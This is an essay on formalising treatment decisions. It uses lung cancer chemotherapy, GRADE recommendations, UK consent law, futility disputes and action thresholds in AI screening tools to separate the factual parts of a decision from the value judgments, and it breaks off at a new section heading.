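# Treatment choice, patient autonomy and the limits of algorithmic decisions

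## What does it mean to formalise a treatment decision?

A treatment decision is a choice between ways of managing an illness, including leaving the disease itself untreated. Doctors long made such choices by judgment alone. Over the past half-century, professional societies, hospitals and insurers have replaced part of that judgment with guidelines, checklists, points scores that sort patients by risk and, more recently, AI models. Formalising a decision means replacing judgment in it with explicit rules that give the same output for the same input. Any such set of rules is an algorithm in the broad sense, whether a nurse follows it from a card or a computer runs it.

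Much of medicine gains from formal rules. A patient with a broken hip should not get worse care because a different surgeon is on duty. But while a trial can establish whether a drug shrinks tumours, it can't establish whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects. Two well-informed people can answer that question differently without either being mistaken. The effect of formalising a decision therefore depends on which part of it the rules replace.

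### The five parts of a decision

Any treatment decision contains five things:

1. **Options**: the treatments open to the patient, including no treatment.
2. **Probabilities**: how likely each outcome is under each option.
3. **Values**: how good or bad each outcome would be for this patient.
4. **A combining rule**: the method that turns probabilities and values into a choice.
5. **Authority**: the person or body whose answer counts.

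When advanced non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer, keeps growing through platinum-based chemotherapy and immunotherapy, a patient may have to choose between docetaxel with palliative care and palliative care alone. Docetaxel is an older chemotherapy drug that patients usually receive every three weeks. Palliative care treats pain, breathlessness and distress. *Therapy for Stage IV Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Without Driver Alterations*, a regularly updated guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), recommends it early in the disease and alongside cancer treatment, which is why both options include it.

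How long people live on docetaxel is a factual question. *Docetaxel in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Theriau, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial evidence that established the drug for this use, in which median survival (the time by which half the patients had died) was 7.0 months with docetaxel and 4.6 months without it. The paper's own study covers 285 patients who took the drug at three Ontario cancer centres between 2011 and 2020. Their median survival was 6.5 months, ranging from 8.5 months among fully active patients to 4.3 months among those no longer well enough to work. Tumours shrank in about one patient in ten, and those patients lived a median of 17.2 months. In six out of ten, the cancer grew despite treatment. Every patient in the study took docetaxel, so it cannot show how long they would have lived without it. The figure of 2.4 extra months therefore still rests on research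 from before immunotherapy.

Theriau and colleagues did not record side effects, so that information has to come from other trials. The review *Efficacy and Safety of Antibody-Drug Conjugates for Lung Cancer Therapy* summarises a recent trial comparing docetaxel with a newer drug, in which 42.1% of the docetaxel patients had a severe side effect and about a third lost hair. The most common severe effect is a shortage of white blood cells, which leaves a patient open to infection. *Drug Development in Non-Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* gives a rate of 37.5% for this shortage and 1.5% for severe nausea. Chemotherapy does not always make patients feel worse. *Eligibility of patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* cites an older trial of a different drug combination in which quality of life improved over the first six weeks with chemotherapy and got worse without it,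 presumably because the cancer itself was making people ill.

These findings are all about probabilities, and better studies would make them more precise. None of them can determine how much two extra months are worth to someone waiting for a grandchild to be born, or how bad another round of hospital visits would be for someone who wants to stay at home.

### How rules take over each part

ASCO's guideline formalises the options that patients are given. Under it, clinicians "should offer" docetaxel to patients in this position, who remain free to decline it. Funding rules also limit the options, though less visibly. Theriau and colleagues note that American patients can have docetaxel together with a second drug, ramucirumab, but Canada does not fund the combination, so a patient in Ontario has fewer options. Writing such rules still takes judgment. ASCO grades the evidence for docetaxel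 as low-certainty, but decided that it justified a strong recommendation.

Probabilities are the most familiar part of a treatment decision to formalise. A survival calculator could use the Ontario results. After adjustment for other factors, patients in poor physical condition died at 2.62 times the rate of fully active patients, and patients whose tumours had a mutation in the KRAS gene died at 0.59 times the rate of those without it. Values can be formalised too. A questionnaire can replace a conversation about what matters to the patient, or a designer can build one set of weights into a tool and apply it to everyone.

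For the combining rule, decision theory has a standard candidate. Give each outcome a utility, a number standing for how good it is for a given person. Multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. A stripped-down version shows how much hangs on the values. Treat the trial medians as if they were certain, count a month without chemotherapy as 1, and count a month on docetaxel as *q*. Docetaxel comes out ahead when 7.0 × *q* is greater than 4.6, which means when *q* is above roughly 0.66. A patient who sets *q* at 0.8 gets 5.6 against 4.6 and should take the drug. A patient who sets it at 0.5 gets 3.5 against 4.6 and should not. They have used the same facts and the same arithmetic. (A serious calculation would need the whole spread of survival times. It would also have to defend the assumption that the value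 of a life adds up month by month, which a patient hoping to reach one particular date may well reject.)

Finally, authority can pass to a rule. Many legal systems specify which relative decides for an unconscious patient. A protocol that stops a treatment as soon as a score crosses a threshold goes much further, because nobody at the bedside makes the decision.

A single rule can also combine several parts of a decision without showing that it does. A 2017 paper, *Serum albumin level as a potential marker for deciding chemotherapy*, proposed that the level of a blood protein might help doctors choose between chemotherapy and supportive care for elderly lung cancer patients in poor condition. The evidence came from 59 people. The 31 who had chemotherapy lived a median of 4.7 months and the 28 who did not lived a median of 3.1, but treatment was not assigned at random, and the chemotherapy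 group was in better condition and had higher albumin to begin with. Even if the marker predicted survival perfectly, choosing a cut-off would still mean deciding how much extra life makes chemotherapy worthwhile, which amounts to setting one *q* for everyone in the calculation above.

### Why a proof is different

A treatment decision can be compared with a mathematical proof, in which each step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a stated rule. A computer program can check the proof, and the result is the same whether or not a mathematician wants the theorem to be true. Mathematics has a correctness criterion, which is a standard that separates right answers from wrong ones whatever the judge's priorities.

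The lung cancer decision would lack such a standard even if medicine were certain. Suppose the person knew exactly what would happen under each option, 7.0 months with docetaxel and 4.6 without, with every day of both described in advance. No probabilities would be left to estimate, but the person would still have to decide. An algorithm doesn't supply the missing standard by being consistent, either. A program that recommended docetaxel to every patient would be consistent, but it would be wrong for anyone with a *q* of 0.5.

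The most widely taught framework in medical ethics, by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four principles: respect for autonomy (a person's authority to run their own life by their own values), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including in the sharing of resources). All four apply to the lung cancer case. Beneficence favours the chance of longer life, but also relief of symptoms. Nonmaleficence counts against a drug that causes severe side effects in four in ten patients. Justice is relevant to whether a health service should pay, and autonomy to whose view prevails.

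The framework does not rank its four principles. The British Medical Journal article *Medical ethics*, which recommends them as a common moral language for doctors, states that they "do not provide ordered rules". Each principle is binding only *prima facie*, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* explains that such a duty holds unless it conflicts with a stronger one, and that which duty is stronger depends on the case.

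Someone could add a ranking of longer life against comfort, but it would have to come from outside the four principles. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that weighing one principle against another always involves some view of what is good and bad for people, and that the four principles contain no such view. That argument is enough for the lung cancer case, but Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, considers a further obstacle, the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what morality requires. If that thesis is true, even very detailed versions of the principles would leave some decisions to judgment.

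### Expertise in facts and expertise in values

Robert Veatch (1972), in *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age*, denied that medical training gives doctors the standing to make the value judgments in a treatment decision. His example is a doctor counselling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and adds that, "speaking-as-a-physician", this is a risk she shouldn't take. The odds are a medical matter, but whether she should take the risk is a value judgment. Veatch called this move from medical fact to value judgment the "generalization of expertise".

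Veatch preferred a kind of contract between doctor and patient. The patient's values set the framework, the doctor makes the many small decisions within it, and a doctor who cannot in good conscience accept those terms may withdraw. Veatch rejected the "engineering model", in which the doctor only supplies the facts, because it reduces the doctor to a technician and depends on value-free facts. Such facts do not exist, because somebody has to choose which findings count as significant. The same objection applies to a risk calculator.

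In *What Health Care Providers Know*, Daniel Groll (2011) argues that Veatch's later work takes the argument too far. Groll imagines a diabetic patient, Mr Johnson, who could die unless a surgeon removes a gangrenous toe. If Johnson refuses because he believes that amputation does not work, the dispute is about means, and medical evidence can resolve it. If he refuses because he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, the dispute is about ends, and no study could resolve it. Veatch could accept this distinction, but he later claimed that doctors hardly ever know what is best for their patients. Groll replies that someone can know the answer to a question without having special expertise in it. A doctor may know perfectly well that dying for a toe is a bad decision, even though that knowledge does not come from medical expertise.

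Groll seems right about this, but the 1972 argument still holds, at least for formalisation. A clinical guideline gets its authority from clinical evidence, which bears on means. Its writers may have excellent judgement about ends, but building that judgement into a rule gives it a medical authority that the evidence doesn't support. The writers may not even agree with each other about ends. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus*, a 2015 article on end-of-life care, points out that professionals who share an understanding of the facts may still apply different values to them.

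### Shared decision making and three kinds of care

Veatch's contract is an early form of what is now called shared decision making. John Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, adopts a definition of it as helping patients make "informed, values-based choices among two or more medically reasonable alternatives". The clinician contributes the options and the probabilities, and the patient the values. They often use a decision aid, which is a booklet, video or program that sets out the risks and benefits of each option, helps patients work out what matters to them, and coaches them through the choice. The person with lung cancer would hear both medians, the one-in-ten chance that the tumours shrink and the rate of severe side effects, and then talk about what they want from the coming months.

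Guidelines leave room for some of this. ASCO's *Stage IV Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer without Driver Alterations* (2024) advises that where several treatments have equally strong support, clinicians should discuss efficacy and toxicity with each patient before choosing one. That discussion is about which drug to have, not the larger question of whether to have any.

Wennberg, a doctor at Dartmouth Medical School, came to shared decision making from statistics. In the early 1970s he and a colleague, Alan Gittelsohn, began comparing how often neighbouring areas used the same treatments and found large differences. Wennberg later sorted care into three categories, each with its own typical fault.

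| Category | What should or does govern its use | Example | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective care | Benefits so far outweigh risks that virtually every patient with the condition should have it | Beta-blocker drugs after a heart attack | Underuse |
| Preference-sensitive care | Options involve trade-offs that patients weigh differently | Removing the breast or only the tumour in early breast cancer | Misuse: the choice follows the doctor's opinion |
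| Supply-sensitive care | The number of available beds and specialists drives how often patients use them | Hospital stays and repeat visits in chronic illness | Overuse |

A fixed rule has a different effect in each category of care. Checklists belong in effective care. Wennberg cites a 2003 study by Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues in which American patients received recommended care less than 55% of the time, and a reminder to prescribe a beta-blocker goes against almost nobody's values. A rule that sent every woman with early breast cancer for a mastectomy would make treatment uniform but would still be misuse, since survival is about the same with either operation and the two leave women with different things to live with afterwards. For supply-sensitive care, Wennberg found little to base a rule on, because medical textbooks contained no evidence-based guidance on when to admit a chronically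 ill patient to hospital or how soon to see the patient again.

Care for the person with lung cancer falls into two of these categories. Whether to take docetaxel is a preference-sensitive choice. The number of scans, specialist visits and hospital days during the same months is supply-sensitive, and cancer is one of Wennberg's examples of supply-sensitive care.

Even effective care depends on patients' values. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-Sensitive Care*, a brief from the research programme Wennberg helped to build, lists surgical repair as the treatment for a hip fracture, with "No alternatives" beside it. A patient could refuse the operation, but hardly anyone does, because nearly everyone weighs pain and immobility against surgery in the same way. Amputating a gangrenous toe to save a life would surely also count as effective care, but Mr Johnson weighs the options differently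 and would rather keep the toe.

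## Which parts of the decision have a correct answer?

Wennberg's categories classify whole treatments, but even a treatment nearly everyone wants can be wrong for a particular person, as Mr Johnson's toe shows. Guideline panels, courts and hospitals still have to decide, for each recommendation, lawsuit or patient, whether an expert's answer or the patient's own should prevail. Each group has a working rule for this, but in each case experts make more of the value judgments than the rule's wording suggests.

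### Advice that nearly everyone would take

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that rates the evidence and the recommendation separately. As Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues explain in *GRADE guidelines* (2013), a panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes "all or almost all informed people" would choose the treatment. It makes a weak recommendation when it believes most would but a substantial number would not. Panels may call weak recommendations "conditional" because some readers confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence.

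Folate before and during pregnancy is an example of a strong recommendation. The supplement is cheap, has no proven adverse effects and prevents catastrophic defects of the brain and spine, so it's hard to imagine an informed woman turning it down. Chemotherapy for early breast cancer gets a weak recommendation. Most women would take it, but a fair number would refuse because they feel a small possible gain in survival does not justify the suffering.

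The grade of a recommendation affects how doctors and health services use it. After a strong recommendation, doctors may spend less time on the choice and more on helping patients stick to the treatment. A health service can also turn the recommendation into a performance measure, such as the share of patients who get the drug. Andrews and colleagues consider that inappropriate for a weak recommendation, unless the measure is whether patients got the information and help they needed to choose by their own values. In a hypothetical case where three in ten well-informed women would refuse chemotherapy, a clinic that treats 95% of its patients has probably overridden or misinformed some of them, yet it would rank highest if clinics were judged only on the share treated.

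*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) keeps the two grades but considers patients' values earlier. Panels start from evidence about those values and choose, for each outcome, the smallest difference that patients perceive as important. When the certainty of the evidence is low, the recommendation should be conditional in all but special circumstances. ASCO's recommendation of docetaxel is strong despite low-certainty evidence, so it would need a special justification. GRADE has traditionally accepted life-threatening illness as one, and advanced lung cancer surely qualifies. That excuses the weak evidence, but it doesn't establish that almost all informed patients would set *q*, the worth of a month on docetaxel, above 0.66.

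GRADE cleverly replaces the question of which option is better, which has no criterion for correctness, with the factual question of what informed people would choose. Researchers could answer the factual question by informing a large group of patients and counting their choices. But as with surgery for a broken hip, near-unanimous agreement is still a fact about people's priorities.

Panels with different priorities can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the panel for diseased leg arteries recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding large expenditures for small gains. Andrews and colleagues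 call both recommendations appropriate, given each panel's stated values.

Both panels printed the values behind their recommendation beside it, so a reader with other priorities can depart from it. This doesn't settle how many people can disagree with a recommendation before it should no longer be called strong. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* describes a strong recommendation as one that almost all informed people would choose. The *Canadian Society of Nephrology methods in developing and adapting clinical practice guidelines* requires only most people, with "only a small proportion" who would not want the treatment. Neither gives a number. For a patient in that small proportion, a performance measure based on the recommendation creates pressure to accept treatment, however good the evidence.

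### Material risks and reasonable options

Courts face the same problem when a patient sues a doctor for saying too little. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of Nadine Montgomery, who had insulin-dependent diabetes, was just over five feet tall, and gave birth in 1999. Babies of diabetic mothers can have unusually broad shoulders, and in 9 to 10% of these mothers' deliveries the shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Staff can usually free the baby, but about one such emergency in 500 injures the nerves of the arm, and fewer than one in 1,000 cuts off enough oxygen to cause cerebral palsy or death.

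The obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell Mrs Montgomery any of this. She testified that the risk of a grave outcome was very small, that any diabetic woman who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, and that caesareans for everyone were "not in the maternal interests". Mrs Montgomery's son was deprived of oxygen during the delivery and has cerebral palsy.

Under her formal rule, McLellan usually offered diabetic mothers a caesarean when the baby's estimated weight reached 4.5 kilograms, but she lowered the threshold to 4 kilograms for Mrs Montgomery, who was small. From the last scan, she estimated 3.9 kilograms. Such estimates can be out by 10% either way, but McLellan ignored this margin because otherwise "you would be sectioning virtually all diabetics". The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. Although the rule was expressed as a weight, a view about how many caesareans are too many determined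 both the cut-off and the decision to ignore the margin of error.

The UK Supreme Court separated two tasks that McLellan had treated as one. Working out a treatment's risks takes professional skill, but the decision to take those risks belongs to the patient, who may have reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to tell patients about every material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and what alternatives are available.

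Under the older *Bolam* test, a doctor who did not tell a patient about a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. The judges objected that this protected differences between doctors that came from their attitudes to patients rather than from medical science. Such differences are not legitimate, because legitimate variation comes from the informed values of the people entitled to decide.

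*Montgomery* also obliges doctors to mention reasonable alternatives, and eight years later the same court decided who judges what is reasonable. Neil McCulloch had gone into hospital with chest pain. His cardiologist did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court found that the cardiologist had not been negligent, and it returned to the *Bolam* test for this part of the decision. Suppose ten treatments are possible and the doctor, with the support of a responsible body of opinion, considers four reasonable. The doctor must discuss those four but need not mention the other six, even knowing that other responsible doctors would offer them.

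The family's lawyer, Robert Weir, argued that a doctor's assessment of "clinical suitability" contains a value judgment with which the patient may disagree. The court answered that his approach would make doctors describe treatments they thought unsuitable, give patients too much information, and leave doctors unsure what a judge would later call reasonable. Those are good practical reasons for letting doctors shorten the list of treatments they discuss, but they don't show that shortening it is a purely medical act. A doctor can drop a treatment because it wouldn't work in this patient, or because its risks look too high for what it offers. The second reason involves weighing risks against benefits, which *Montgomery* had left to the patient. The court treated both reasons as matters of professional skill.

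The facts of *McCulloch* are closer to a question of what works, since the doctors disagreed about treating a man with no current pain and no firm diagnosis. A variant of Mrs Montgomery's case is more troubling. If a responsible body of obstetricians had considered a caesarean unreasonable for a baby under 4.5 kilograms, a doctor who shared that view would not have had to offer one, though the doctor would still have had to warn about shoulder dystocia. The court noted that no such body of opinion existed in the real case. Similarly, an oncologist could leave docetaxel out of the options presented to a frail patient, who might never hear that some doctors would have given it.

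### Treatment that cannot work and treatment that is not worth it

In disputes about futility, the patient or family usually wants a treatment that the doctor wants to refuse. Doctors broadly agree that they have no duty to give futile treatment, and Britain's General Medical Council supports them. But as *Expensive care?* points out, the council's guidance does not explain when a treatment is futile. Under an influential definition by Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues, treatment is quantitatively futile if it has less than a 1% chance of success, and qualitatively futile if it merely preserves unconsciousness or leaves the patient totally dependent on intensive care. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* reports different cut-offs in trauma care, where a 90% or 95% predicted risk of death may be enough. Treatment that offers a one-in-twelve chance of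 survival would therefore be futile under the 90% cut-off, but not under the 95% cut-off or Schneiderman's 1% cut-off.

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader objected to the whole idea of medical futility in 1992. *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, by Solomon, Lewis and colleagues, quotes their line that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled". Calling a treatment futile presents a choice about values as though it were a finding. Veatch and Spicer argue in *Physicians Should Not Be Allowed To Refuse to Treat* that in virtually all futility disputes, both sides accept that the treatment could have a certain effect but disagree about whether that effect has any value. For example, a family and a doctor may agree that a ventilator can keep an unconscious person breathing, but the family may think that worth doing and the doctor may not.

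Five intensive-care societies adopted much of this objection in *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), which Truog co-wrote. The statement reserves the word "futile" for a treatment that cannot achieve its physiological goal. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* gives examples, such as an antibiotic for an infection known to resist it, or resuscitation when massive, irreversible bleeding has stopped the heart. Clinicians should refuse these treatments and explain why. If a treatment has some chance of doing what the patient wants, but clinicians believe they have ethical grounds to withhold it, it is only "potentially inappropriate".

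Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015) sets out the societies' procedure for handling these requests. The hospital brings in expert negotiators, gives the family notice, gets a second opinion and puts the case to a committee. It then offers to transfer the patient, tells the family about outside appeals, and finally carries out the decision. If the patient is deteriorating too fast for this, and the clinicians are highly certain that the request falls outside accepted practice, they should refuse it and follow as much of the procedure as they can. A procedure makes sense where there is no criterion for a correct decision, because it can be fair or unfair even when nobody could check its result.

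In *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016), Kon, Shepard and colleagues proposed a clearer rule, that intensive care is generally inappropriate when there is no reasonable expectation that the patient will survive outside acute care, or will recover enough brain function to perceive the benefits of treatment. They supported this with surveys in which most people agreed, though by widely varying majorities. Asked to imagine themselves in a permanent coma, 94% of patients with chronic lung disease would not have wanted a ventilator, but only 58% of homeless people said the same. By GRADE's standard, the second figure would support a conditional recommendation at best. The review also left out research from Asia and the Middle East, on the ground that people there tend to have different standards of futility, so the agreement it found is poor evidence for a general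 rule.

Kon and colleagues allow exceptions to their definition. For example, a woman with end-stage cancer who will never leave the hospital may want to stay alive until her daughter arrives to say goodbye, and intensive care may then be appropriate for a time. It is appropriate because it helps her do something she wants, even though her chance of leaving the hospital is the same as that of a patient for whom it would be inappropriate.

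The review *Admission to intensive care* adopts the definition from Kon and colleagues and describes applying it as "a specialist medical judgment". This is only partly right, because specialists can judge whether a patient will survive outside hospital, but their training does not establish that survival outside hospital is what matters. This is another example of Veatch's generalisation of expertise, and an AI tool that models doctors' futility judgments would copy the value judgment along with the prediction.

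An article from the Catholic Health Association concedes that medical judgments are "never value free" but still concludes that doctors should not offer futile treatments. It argues that professional standards, such as not causing suffering without proportionate benefit, are part of what medicine is, and that a doctor who drops them because a patient asks is no longer practising medicine. Doctors should not be expected to provide every treatment a patient requests. But a refusal on these grounds rests on conscience or professional ethics, which a family can contest, and a doctor who calls the treatment "futile" tells the family that there is nothing to discuss.

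### The case for letting rules predict

GRADE's evidence ratings, the risks in *Montgomery* and the strict sense of futility all depend on predictions, and formal rules have their best record in prediction. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weighed information about a person in their heads with formulas that combined the same kinds of information using fixed weights. He found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in almost all of them the formula did as well as the expert or better.

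William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and experts on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6 to 16%, and the rest were roughly level. More experienced judges did not close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview with the patient, which counts against the view that a good prognosis depends on talking to the patient.

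Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same weight to the same symptom every time, while a tired doctor does not. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built statistical models of how individual clinical psychologists made diagnoses. Most of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, because they applied the same reasoning without the lapses.

Meehl accepted that a formula should sometimes be overridden. An equation might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Rare, decisive facts like this will always turn up in medicine, but clinicians who are allowed to override a formula tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

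This evidence is the best argument for formalising the factual parts of a treatment decision, which would serve patient autonomy as much as efficiency. A patient given an inaccurate prognosis can't choose well, whatever their values. Kon and colleagues report that health professionals in intensive care are often too pessimistic, so a doctor's error may decide whether a patient gets treatment at all. They also warn that for many patients neither doctors nor scoring systems predict very accurately, which is a reason to improve the scores and to be honest about the poor ones.

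The evidence comparing experts with formulas covers only questions whose answers can be checked. Each study needs a recorded outcome, such as a death, a relapse or a confirmed diagnosis, against which to score both. No recorded outcome can settle whether two more months of life are worth the nausea. Goldberg's result has the same limit. A model of doctors' prognoses can be more accurate than the doctors because their lapses lead to wrong predictions, but a model of their views about which lives are worth prolonging will only make those views more uniform.

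### From a probability to an action

A small, easily overlooked step separates the prediction from the treatment. Suppose a woman has a probability *p* of having breast cancer after a mammogram, and the clinic must either recall her for a biopsy or send her home. Let *B* be the harm of a needless biopsy and *M* the harm of a missed cancer, each measured against the outcome if the clinic had chosen correctly.

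If the clinic recalls her, it makes a mistake only when she has no cancer, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *B*. If it sends her home, it makes a mistake only when she has cancer, so the expected harm is *p* × *M*. The two are equal when (1 − *p*) × *B* = *p* × *M*. Solving for *p* gives the action threshold, the probability above which recall is the better choice:

*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *M*) = harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative)

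Take a woman who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Her threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Another woman, who has perhaps had a bad experience of surgery, considers it 4 times as bad, and her threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Both have a 10% risk. For the first woman, going home has an expected harm of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and a biopsy has one of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she should have the biopsy. For the second, going home scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 against the same 0.9, and she should go home. (How to measure such harms, and whether people should simply minimise the expected total, are problems of their own.)

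Of 100 women with a 10% risk of cancer, about 10 have it. Recalling all 100 would lead to about 90 needless biopsies, while recalling none would miss about 10 cancers. Women disagree about which is worse, and no further fact about the 100 would settle it.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a threshold how heavily one error is weighted against the other. Anyone who builds a threshold into a machine has therefore set that weighting, knowingly or not.

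| Threshold for recall | The weighting that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 5% | A missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy |
| 20% | A missed cancer is 4 times as bad |
| 50% | The two are equally bad |
| 70% | A needless biopsy is 2.3 times as bad as a missed cancer |
| 90% | A needless biopsy is 9 times as bad |

The 70% figure comes from *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to illustrate how software might turn a probability into the advice "recall recommended". Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) suggests 90% for a patient averse to treatment. Both numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a threshold can look reasonable while implying something that very few patients believe.

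Birch and colleagues object to built-in thresholds because setting one means weighing the two errors against each other, and a programmer who sets the same threshold for everybody has done that weighing for every patient. The doctor may see only the recommendation and never learn that the machine's estimate was 10%. Birch and colleagues want the software either to show the doctor the raw probability or to adjust its threshold to the patient, using a short questionnaire the patient completes beforehand. One sample question asks whether the patient would rather risk surgical complications to treat a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one.

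Birch and colleagues compare six ways of arranging the screening. Their comparison suggests that giving a human the last word, a common reassurance about medical AI, does not ensure that patients' values are considered. In one arrangement, the AI reports a probability and a clinician makes the recommendation without asking the patient anything. Birch and colleagues object to this because a doctor who applies their own fixed threshold to every patient is as indifferent to patients' values as a program that does the same. They also reject an arrangement in which software tailors the recommendation to the patient and no human reads the scan, because patients and the public did not want it in the surveys available at the time.

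The proposal has difficulties, most of which Birch and colleagues acknowledge. The wording of a questionnaire can sway the answers. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused trouble, so they can't weigh it. An estimate from a small or unrepresentative dataset should be given as a range, and a range of 3 to 12% includes the first woman's threshold. The software also needs a default for patients who have no preference or don't want to give one. Someone other than the patient has to make the value judgment of choosing that default, although a default that patients can see and change is much easier to defend than a hidden one.

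A fixed threshold also does harm less often than the objection suggests. At a risk of 60% both women should have the biopsy, and at 1% neither should. The right choice differs between them only when the risk is between 5% and 20%. This explains more exactly when GRADE's strong and conditional recommendations are appropriate. A strong recommendation is safe when the probability of benefit lies outside the range of thresholds that informed people hold, and a conditional one is right when it lies inside that range. A better scan that turned most 10% estimates into 1% or 60% would therefore remove much of the disagreement about whether to have a biopsy, even though the two women would still disagree about how bad a needless one is.

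The same arithmetic applies to the futility cut-offs. If treatment is worth trying only above a 1% chance of success, then one success is worth 99 failed attempts. With a 10% cut-off, it is worth 9. A family that wants to continue treatment at one chance in a thousand may understand the odds and believe that one success is worth 999 failed attempts or more.

### Do the facts already contain values?

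So far, it seems safe to say that experts and their formulas supply the probability and the patient supplies the threshold. Two arguments from the philosophy of science challenge the first half of that claim.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and that this judgment is part of the science. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. In Rudner's example, we should demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete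 evidence. The action threshold expresses the required strength of evidence as a number.

Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. An AI model that shows the doctor only "10%" follows Jeffrey's proposal. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to report a probability of 10%, a scientist must accept that the probability is 10% and so must decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

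Heather Douglas supported this reply with concrete cases in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One concerns slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, because some of the slides were borderline. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer than about raising a false alarm has reason to call a borderline slide malignant. If such pathologists label the images used to train a screening model, the model will give higher probabilities, so its 10% estimate will partly reflect their view of how much evidence is enough to call a slide malignant.

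Hilary Putnam made the other argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He pointed to words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at the same time. No neutral description picks out the same acts, because a person who didn't see what was bad about cruelty wouldn't know which new cases to call cruel. Putnam called this the entanglement of fact and value.

Many medical terms contain a judgment about what matters, including "futile", "benefit", "reasonable alternative" and, less obviously, "severe". Cancer trials generally grade side effects on a scale published by the US National Cancer Institute, where grade 3 means severe. The highest grade for hair loss is 2, so it can't count towards the proportion of patients with severe side effects, however much a patient minds it. The committee that wrote the scale had sensible reasons, since hair loss doesn't put anyone in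 hospital. But it was still making a judgment about what matters, and doctors present the resulting statistic as a fact.

If values reach this far into the facts, one might conclude that no line separates the two. That conclusion would be convenient both for a doctor, who could argue that since every medical judgment contains values, a few more do no harm, and for a patient, who could argue that no prognosis deserves special respect.

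Neither conclusion follows. Once people have agreed what to count as a cancer, a model's probabilities can be right or wrong. Among 1,000 women to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 100 should turn out to have the disease. If 300 do, the model is wrong, whether the person checking fears cancer or surgery. There is no similar check on the first woman's 19 or the second woman's 4, because both women could learn everything about breast cancer and still keep their numbers. Putnam did not object to distinguishing facts from values for a particular purpose, but he rejected the belief that every statement is clearly one or the other.

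The two arguments do move the line between the experts' part of a decision and the patient's, because value judgments can enter even the options and probabilities that experts provide. A doctor may make one when shortening the list of options, a pathologist when labeling a slide, and a committee when deciding which side effects are severe. These judgments are usually smaller than the choice of a threshold, and patients could hardly make each one themselves, but doctors can at least tell them about the ones that might change their decision. For example, docetaxel's rate of severe side effects leaves out hair loss, so a patient with lung cancer who dreads losing their hair needs to hear about that risk separately.

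## How much of the variation in treatment reflects patients' values?

The two women with a 10% risk of breast cancer disagreed about a biopsy because the example gave them different values. Real patients' values differ even more widely. Their treatment also varies widely, but often for other reasons, such as their doctors' beliefs or the number of local hospital beds.

### How much extra life makes chemotherapy worthwhile?

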